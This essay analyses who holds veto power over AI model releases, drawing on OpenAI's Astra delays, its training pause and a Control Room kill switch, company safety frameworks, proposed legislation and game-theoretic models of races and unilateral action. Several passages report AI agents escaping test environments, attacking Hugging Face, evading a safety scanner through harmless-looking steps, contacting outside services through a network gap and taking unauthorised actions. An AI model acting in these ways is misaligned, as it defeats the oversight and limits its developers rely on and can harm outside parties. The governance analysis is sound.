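OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). By then, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

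OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test compares two different models, and OpenAI had worked on some of these training methods for a long time, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

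The delay therefore ended in a narrower release, much like the compromises in the line example. Some of the burden on users shifted from waiting for the model to using it with new safeguards. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defense against cyberattacks, and cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wanted.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so the four-week delay was more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's time as the newest model in its line. Four weeks would be a small part of the two-year useful life assumed in the earlier example. Customers lost less than the eleven-week comparison suggests, because they could keep using the previous model during the delay.

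Not For Private Gain makes a more serious criticism of the case. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it classified Astra as Critical without doing so. The people proposing the release were therefore also deciding which safeguards would be good enough, and neither the safety committee nor any other reviewer had an earlier standard to hold them to.

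### Stops that came late or not at all

The Hugging Face incident also involved decisions not to stop testing. Engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal service. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Not For Private Gain, the company discovered that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had made it public.

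OpenAI staff had the authority to end the evaluation at any of these points but didn't understand how serious the problem was. Another veto over releases would not have helped, since nobody was trying to release anything. The advocates say it isn't known whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes, and the committee could hardly have acted on them if nobody had.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that two months passed between the first signs and an audit that revealed what they meant. They are concerned about what they call review debt, which occurs when a developer starts on the next model before dealing with the problems found in the last one. They suggest that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, and they accept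 that a long review can still be poor.

In the same month, OpenAI paused internal use of another model, which had learned to get around a scanner meant to block forbidden actions. Each step could look harmless on its own, so the company rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. A human reviewer who approves one change at a time could miss the same kind of problem.

#### A faster switch and a slow decision

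OpenAI has since made its research models easier to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes a central system called Control Room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The models also stop if Control Room fails.

The remaining delay comes from people deciding whether to use the switch, which itself needs only 35 seconds. On 20 September, for example, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Under OpenAI's August procedure, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes, although it isn't clear that this alert had that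 priority.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. This pause does better on the test from *Who Can Say No?* than any of the release delays, because OpenAI used its power to stop work, gave the dates and explained what it fixed. However, it did not name the person who ordered the pause.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

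On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's tendency to do things nobody had authorised.

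OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, but neither Jain nor the Associated Press said who made the decision. It could have been the safety committee, the chief executive or another manager. Under the company's published rules, safety staff could not have blocked the release alone. The simplest explanation, though it is a guess, is that they persuaded management.

What this case shows about vetoes depends on why the release was delayed. If the committee forced the delay on managers who wanted to release the model, an added veto stopped a release. If managers agreed with their researchers, good advice was enough. Or managers may have given up on the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the veto worked without being used.

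Circumstances also made caution easier than usual. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. A chief executive who would have released the model in the spring might have chosen to delay it in September, even if no one's formal powers had changed.

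OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The new version number suggests more than a small fix, so the seven weeks before the release probably included ordinary development as well as safety work. That month OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The statement is believable because the company has good reason to notice delays, but it doesn't show how many of the delayed models would have done harm.

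OpenAI's November account of its procedures doesn't make clear whose refusal would be final, either. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group *may* check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release.

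Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording each decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, whether the decision was still reversible, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary that named the decision's owner but kept the challengers' names confidential, so that junior staff could object safely. For GPT-6.1 Astra, even a one-page summary would have shown whether a veto was involved.

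### Going round a review

OpenAI and Microsoft earlier ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before deployment. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's prior approval, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed. The board only learned about the test later, so it could not block it.

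OpenAI's Sam Altman faced a similar accusation at the trial in May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, an expert witness said that a board could not accept such conduct. But the expert was answering a hypothetical question and had no role in deciding whether the accusation was true.

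Both cases concern who decides whether a model needs a review. A chief executive who can declare a model exempt, or a partner company that can call a launch a small test, can avoid even a strong veto. A developer could prevent this by letting the reviewers decide what they review, though they might then ask to see every minor update.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic comes closer to naming the people responsible. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions. If the company can't proceed without the officer's approval, the officer is a veto player. Because the officer is an employee, the protection from removal that Caputo recommended for safety teams would matter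 here too.

Anthropic has also kept one of its models from the general public. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the company gave access to a limited number of organisations, which had grown to 150 in more than 15 countries by June 2026. A group on the chat service Discord got in by guessing the model's web address and using a contractor's access. A restricted release therefore carries some of the risk of a wider one, and a committee needs to ask how well the company can enforce the restriction before approving one.

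The restriction shows that safety concerns can narrow a release, but not that anyone with a veto insisted on it. Anthropic's leaders may simply have preferred a narrow release.

Google DeepMind and Meta have rules that resemble a consent requirement. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has judged its safety case adequate. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, lets a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Neither rule names a person, so both would fail the first part of the test.

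Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described an outsider with the power to stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access as a first step, and OpenAI promised the same. This would help reviewers be better informed, but they would still be advisers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators to have independent funding, a fixed route for escalating concerns, and the power to halt a short list of actions.

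They also cite the Swiss financial regulator as a supervisor whose powers were not enough. It worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Requests and orders from the US government

The clearest outside interventions so far have come from the US government. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 while officials worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told employees the company planned a limited rollout but did not want this arrangement to become permanent.

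Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users after the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, Tech Brew reported. An outside veto holder that doesn't know how easily a developer can cut off some customers but not others may block much more than it intended.

These cases are easier to classify than OpenAI's internal ones because the companies wanted to sell the models and someone else got them to do less than they wanted. But not all government restrictions are safety vetoes in the sense used here, since some have other motives. An order based on nationality, for example, may protect national security without making a model any safer for the people who can still use it.

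### Stops that nobody hears about

Developers decide most of what becomes public, so all of this evidence is selective. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. This is more open than leaving the choice to management alone, but the group's members are company leaders who may have been involved in the decision under discussion. The two formal delays became public through a lawsuit unrelated to those models.

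Companies also have reasons to announce some stops and keep quiet about others. In September 2026, with politicians and the public worried about AI, publicising a delay could improve a developer's reputation. A company that delayed a model for months and then found it harmless would have less reason to say so. The published cases could therefore make vetoes look more accurate than they are. But a stop that prevented a disaster may also look like needless caution, because no disaster followed.

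As with Däubler's cabinet bills, the most important changes may happen too early for anyone to record. An engineer may drop a feature because they expect the safety committee to object, or a manager may add a month of testing before anyone asks for it. Parliaments publish the bills that reach them, but an AI company needn't reveal that it planned a model.

Some of the strongest models may never be considered for release. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A committee with a veto over public release would count each of these as a model held back, but employees and software agents could still be using it every day, with access to the company's code and internal systems. After the Hugging Face incident, a safety veto that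 doesn't cover internal use leaves a large gap.

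## Whether one developer's veto changes what reaches the world

Each stop described so far took place at one company, and whether it protected the public depends partly on what other developers did. If a committee blocks its company's model and a rival starts selling an equally dangerous one a month later, the veto has delayed the harm by a month and the company has lost a product.

### Five developers with similar models

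Suppose *m* developers each have a comparable model up for release, and each requires *n* approvals. If every reviewer independently passes a harmful model with probability *p*, any one developer releases it with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ.

If five developers each have a harmful model and one reviewer who passes 20 per cent of harmful models, as in the earlier examples, the chance that at least one developer releases its harmful model is 67 per cent. A second veto at one developer lowers that chance to 61 per cent, and a second veto at all five lowers it to 18 per cent.

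| Developers with a second veto | Chance of a harmful release | Fall due to the latest veto (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | – |
| 1 | 61% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 3 | 43% | 9.4 |
| 4 | 32% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 18% | 13.6 |

The fifth company to add a veto prevents about twice as much harm as the first, because by then the others are less likely to release the model anyway. The first company therefore bears the full commercial cost for the smallest public benefit. Even a perfect reviewer at one company would only lower the chance of a release to 59 per cent.

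Rivals also make wrongful blocks less harmful to the public. If each reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe models, a company with two vetoes blocks 19 per cent of them. But all five companies would block comparable safe models only about once in 4,000 cases, so customers lose some choice but hardly ever lose the capability. Rivals therefore change the condition for adding a second reviewer. A committee at one of five companies prevents only about 41 per cent as much harm as it would if the company had no rivals (0.8⁴), but the public also loses almost nothing from its wrongful blocks, although the company still loses its sales.

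These results depend on the reviewers' mistakes being independent. Suppose all five companies rely on the same laboratory test, which misses 20 per cent of harmful models. They would then all make the same mistakes, and the chance of a harmful release would be 20 per cent instead of 67. A second reviewer at one company would not reduce it, because the other four would still release their models. If all five added the same second test, the chance would fall to 4 per cent.

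The example also assumes that each developer has only one candidate. With two independent candidates each, the chance of at least one harmful release rises from 67 to 89 per cent. Finally, the example assumes that one harmful release is as bad as five. That is reasonable for published weights that anyone can copy, but less so for a model whose damage grows with its number of users.

### One optimist is enough

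Even developers who all care about the public would release too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but each misjudges its value a little. The action happens if the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, whatever the group's average judgement.

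Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. As Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, all the other bidders thought the item was worth less, so the winner may have paid too much.

In the model, an action has true value *V*, and each of *N* members sees that value plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. This is the five-developer formula with one approval each, except that the chance of a mistake depends on how bad the action is. If the action's value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single member acts 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50 per cent with four members and 58 per cent with five. If the value is −2, the chance with five members is only 11 per cent. Extra developers therefore increase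 the danger most when a model is moderately harmful and reasonable people could think it safe.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Members can share their evidence, although they may still disagree. They can defer to the group, for example by a majority vote among everyone able to act. Or each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, this last remedy means a member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

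The same problem appears in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A developer with several safety vetoes faces both problems. Its most pessimistic reviewer decides whether it releases a system, but what reaches the world still depends on the most optimistic company in the industry.

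This changes what a careful reviewer should infer from being pivotal. Inside the company, a reviewer's vote matters only if the colleagues have approved, and their approval is evidence that the model is safe. But when any developer could cause the harm, the vote matters to the world only if every rival has refused, which is evidence that the model is harmful. In the five-developer example, a refusal is eight times as likely for a harmful model as for a safe one. Refusals by four rivals therefore multiply the odds of harm by about 4,100, while a colleague's approval and the reviewer's own good test result each divide them by 4.5. If 5 per cent of candidates are harmful, the model is still about 91 per cent likely to be harmful after all this evidence, and the reviewer should refuse it.

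The lack of rival releases is evidence of danger only if rivals had a comparable model and chose not to release it. A developer that is well ahead sees no rival releases because nobody else has a comparable model. Developers could distinguish the two cases by telling each other when they hold a model back and why.

#### Has acting alone usually been bad?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia does support the advice, because many people could have brought them before Thomas Austin did in 1859, and the rabbits later ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the concession and argues that acting without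 wide consent has mostly been beneficial.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that people in the past were often too deferential, so a stronger tendency to act alone could have done some good. AI developers are hardly too deferential. They also earn money from releases, whereas everyone in the model cares only about the common good, so the model probably understates the tendency to release.

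### When rivals react

So far, each developer has judged its own model without regard to what the others do. In a race, one company's caution may change how careful the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, the probability that its AI would be safe. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins.

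Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It gains by doing so if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses exactly Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

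Suppose the leader's safety committee can veto anything below a higher standard, and the runner-up knows this. The paper doesn't discuss vetoes, but its assumptions imply the following results for two teams.

| Safety the leader must reach | Winner | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 (no added veto) | Leader | 60% |
| 0.5 | Runner-up | 70% |
| 0.6 | Runner-up | 60% |
| 0.8 | Runner-up | 40% |
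| 1 | Runner-up | 20% |

A slightly stricter standard for the leader makes the outcome worse because a less careful rival wins the race, but a much stricter one makes it better, even though the leader still loses. The runner-up has to be only a little faster than the leader to win, so when the leader slows down a lot, the runner-up can be careful too. The leader would never choose the much stricter standard without a binding veto, since it would rather win.

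The benefit disappears if a third team is close behind. Suppose it trails the runner-up by only 0.05. If the leader's committee insists on a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up, worried about the third team, chooses a level of only 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises to 90 per cent. A strict veto at the leading developer therefore looks much better when that developer has one serious rival than when it has several close behind.

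Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams, more enmity between them and, less obviously, more information about capabilities can each increase the danger. Information can do this because a runner-up can calculate exactly which safety precautions to skip only if it knows how far ahead the leader is.

The real race is less winner-takes-all than this, since several companies sell similar models, but they face similar pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They also blame investors, citing an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Money committed years ahead pays off only if development continues quickly.

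In the five-developer example, one company's second veto reduces the danger by only about a tenth, but that is enough to make "no safer" too strong as a general rule. The effect could be much larger or smaller depending on how soon a rival catches up and what kind of harm the company was worried about.

### How much a delay postpones

A veto at the leading developer postpones a dangerous capability by the length of the delay or by the time rivals need to catch up, whichever is shorter. If rivals are three months behind, a two-month delay postpones the capability by two months, and a one-year delay postpones it by only three months. A veto at a developer that is behind postpones nothing, because a rival already sells the capability.

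Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates predate most of the progress of 2026, and the gap between the leading American companies is probably shorter than both of these gaps.

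OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released its successor seven weeks later, a shorter gap than either of Epoch AI's estimates. By those estimates, developers that publish their weights would not have caught up in that time, although another leading company might have. General benchmarks can't show whether one did, because a rival may match a model at programming and still lack its skill at breaking into networks. To test whether rivals replace a withheld model, researchers would need to record when each developer first passes a given danger threshold and compare those dates with the dates on which others held models back.

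#### Harms that a rival cannot replace

Blocking a model prevents some harms whatever rivals do. If a model ignores the limits its developer sets, blocking it removes that danger, even if a rival releases a model with the same fault and so creates a separate one. But if a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, blocking it may not prevent an attack, because the attacker can use another company's model that gives the same help.

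The many-developer formula does not apply to such harms. In the example, a second veto cuts the chance that a company releases its own faulty model from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, whatever the other four companies do. OpenAI's reported reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a tendency to take unauthorised actions, is of this kind, as are escapes from a test environment and thefts of a model's weights. A rival's release could more easily have undone the benefit of delaying GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, because attackers can use cybersecurity skill from any company's model.

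A safety committee could use this distinction in its decisions. For a harm specific to the model, it should ignore rivals. For a harm that rivals' models could also cause, it should ask how long a delay would postpone the capability and what could be done in that time. Even a few weeks can be valuable if software companies use them to fix the vulnerabilities the model is good at finding.

### Whether rivals follow

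A veto could also affect rivals by example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that companies influence each other this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

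The mechanism is plausible, since Belfield also traced the power of AI staff to their scarcity. But the evidence comes from Amodei, who heads a company that benefits from the claim. He also admits that although the effect is strongest for the leading company, taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

Events in 2026 fit the idea only partly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its training pause in August. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

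Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay and that the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI may have influenced each other, but they may also have been responding to the same escapes, resignations and public alarm. OpenAI clearly matched only one of Anthropic's practices, the promise of access for outside evaluators, which costs far less than delaying a model.

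Anthropic's new waiting period shows how competition weakens a voluntary rule. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times attributes to the pressure to keep pace. The wait also delays progress by less than its full length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If progress without any AI help would be half as fast, a 14-day wait loses at most about a week of progress, and less if older models can keep helping.

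#### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety rules let them relax their own safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, so that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

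Each clause makes sense for a single company, since keeping a costly safeguard does little good if an attacker can switch to an unprotected rival. The problem arises when several companies reason this way. In the five-developer example, removing any one company would lower the chance of a harmful release from 67 per cent to 59. Each company can therefore correctly say that it adds only 8 percentage points, even though the combined risk is 67 per cent.

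The clauses also give the least careful developer some influence over other developers' standards. A committee that has to apply such a clause should at least confine it to replaceable harms, because a rival's lack of safeguards is no reason to relax protection against a fault in the company's own model.

### A veto over every developer

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays asking for limits on the whole industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind called for strict limits the same day. The proposals differ mainly in who would have a veto.

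OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also defends competition, which it says gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Parekh (2026) writes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the essay names no government role and no means of enforcement. The plan as it stands therefore adds no veto player.

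Amodei wants the government to become a veto player. In Parekh's summary, public agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would stop models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security, following a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even without an imminent danger.

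#### The leaked bill

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft law that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft gave the government a much weaker power. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

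Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

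In veto player theory, the draft makes release the default and gives both the department and the court a veto over any *block*. Suppose the department would try to block 80 per cent of harmful models and 10 per cent of safe ones, and the court, judging independently, is equally accurate. Together they would block 64 per cent of harmful models and 1 per cent of safe ones, while an agency that could act alone would block 80 and 10 per cent. The second approval again trades one kind of mistake for the other, but here fewer safe models are blocked and more harmful ones are released. Requiring proof of imminence would increase harmful releases further, because tests before a release seldom show that a disaster is about to happen.

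The draft would also override some state laws and prevent other agencies from suspending a model. Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets standards for independent evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei asks for much more in his November essay than the draft contained.

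#### One agency or five committees

A government veto applies to every developer, so rivals cannot release what it blocks, but this also makes its wrongful blocks more serious. In the earlier example, five developers each have one reviewer. If an agency with the same accuracy as those reviewers also judges each capability once for all five developers, the chance of a harmful release falls from 67 per cent to 13. However, the agency also keeps 10 per cent of safe capabilities off the market entirely. If 95 of every 100 candidates are safe and 5 are harmful, the agency is worthwhile when a harmful release does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

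Second vetoes inside all five companies would do nearly as well against harmful models, at 18 per cent, and would almost never keep a safe capability from the public. This suggests that the government could instead require every developer by law to have an independent second reviewer, and check that each reviewer can refuse a release, without making the release decisions itself.

The advantage depends on the five reviewers using different tests and staying independent of their employers. If they share blind spots, they behave like a single agency, and if managers choose them, they may be absorbed. A single agency is also better for the most dangerous models, because a mistake by any one of the five reviewers could be disastrous.

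### Capture and arbitrary use

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, often by making it harder for new competitors. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reported that Sacks had made a similar charge in September. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

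The worry has some basis, because a company with billions in revenue can handle audits and a 90-day wait more easily than a small one can. But a rule that applies only above a high capability threshold would mostly bind the companies asking for it. The leaked draft suggests a different form of capture, in which a developer writes the law so that the regulator can hardly ever stop that developer. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules on everyone.

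Anthropic has reason for that fear, since a government order led it to withdraw two models for all users in June. A government with a veto might use it to punish a company or win a political concession. The defined process that Amodei asks for would make this harder, and so would a right of appeal. Requiring court approval before every block would protect developers even more, but the agency would miss more dangers, as the leaked draft shows. One compromise would let the agency impose a short block by itself and require a court to approve any extension.

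### Rivals abroad

A national veto also doesn't bind foreign developers. If the agency in the example governs only four of the five companies, the chance of a harmful release is 29 per cent instead of 13. That is still less than half the original 67 per cent, so a foreign rival weakens the case for a national veto but doesn't eliminate it. The veto also remains just as effective against harms specific to the models it covers.

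Many people worry more about losing the lead than about any one release. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The size of the lead limits how long a national veto can hold models back. Suppose developers bring out three generations of models a year and wait 60 to 90 days after each. If all work stopped during the waits, they would lose six to nine months a year, about as much as the seven-month lead Epoch AI estimated. But Amodei's wait only stops a new model from helping to build the next one, and other research continues. If that research goes at half speed, the loss is three to four and a half months a year. That would still use up a seven-month lead in about two years, unless the rival slowed down too.

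Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down to give safety work time to keep up with capabilities. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the more ambitious global agreements unlikely. They respond that rivals have verified each other's compliance before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

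#### Several states, each with a veto

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could share control of AI development. Each AI chip would contain a secure processor that enforces agreed rules about what the chip may run. A small set of major states or blocs, the "approvers", would all have to sign every change to those rules, so any one of them could veto a change.

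Unanimity makes it hard for some states to turn the rules against another, but it also means a new restriction passes only if every approver thinks the risk justifies it. As Aarne and Petrie point out, the approver most willing to take risks then sets the level of risk for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include someone even more willing. A veto over new safety restrictions favours development because the old, looser rules stay in force when a restriction is blocked.

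The default changes if the rules expire. In the basic design, each set of rules lasts for a limited time, perhaps three months, and the chips lock down if nobody has approved a new set. Any approver can then stop frontier AI everywhere by refusing to sign, which strengthens the position of both the most cautious state and the most unscrupulous one. A state could demand concessions for its signature, and a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could gain by disabling everyone else's.

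Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. With three approvers, any two could still pressure the third by refusing to extend. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. They also consider keeping the full veto, on the grounds that a technology that might endanger everyone should advance only with the consent of all major powers.

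An agreement also has to hold when its parties can cheat. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that each choose between complying and secretly breaking the rules, with an unrestricted race once either side detects a violation. They conclude that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though the model allows only two actions and two outcomes. Inspectors can detect tampering without checking every chip. If they take apart one finished device in a thousand and someone has tampered with 1,000 devices, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

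A less drastic default would make the veto easier to accept. When the rules expired, the chips could revert to a basic set of rules that allowed ordinary use of existing models but no frontier research. A refusal to sign would then stop new development without switching off services that hospitals and businesses rely on. Aarne and Petrie warn that this default would be technically very hard to build into the first versions of the chips, and that major states would probably not accept being barred from frontier research indefinitely.
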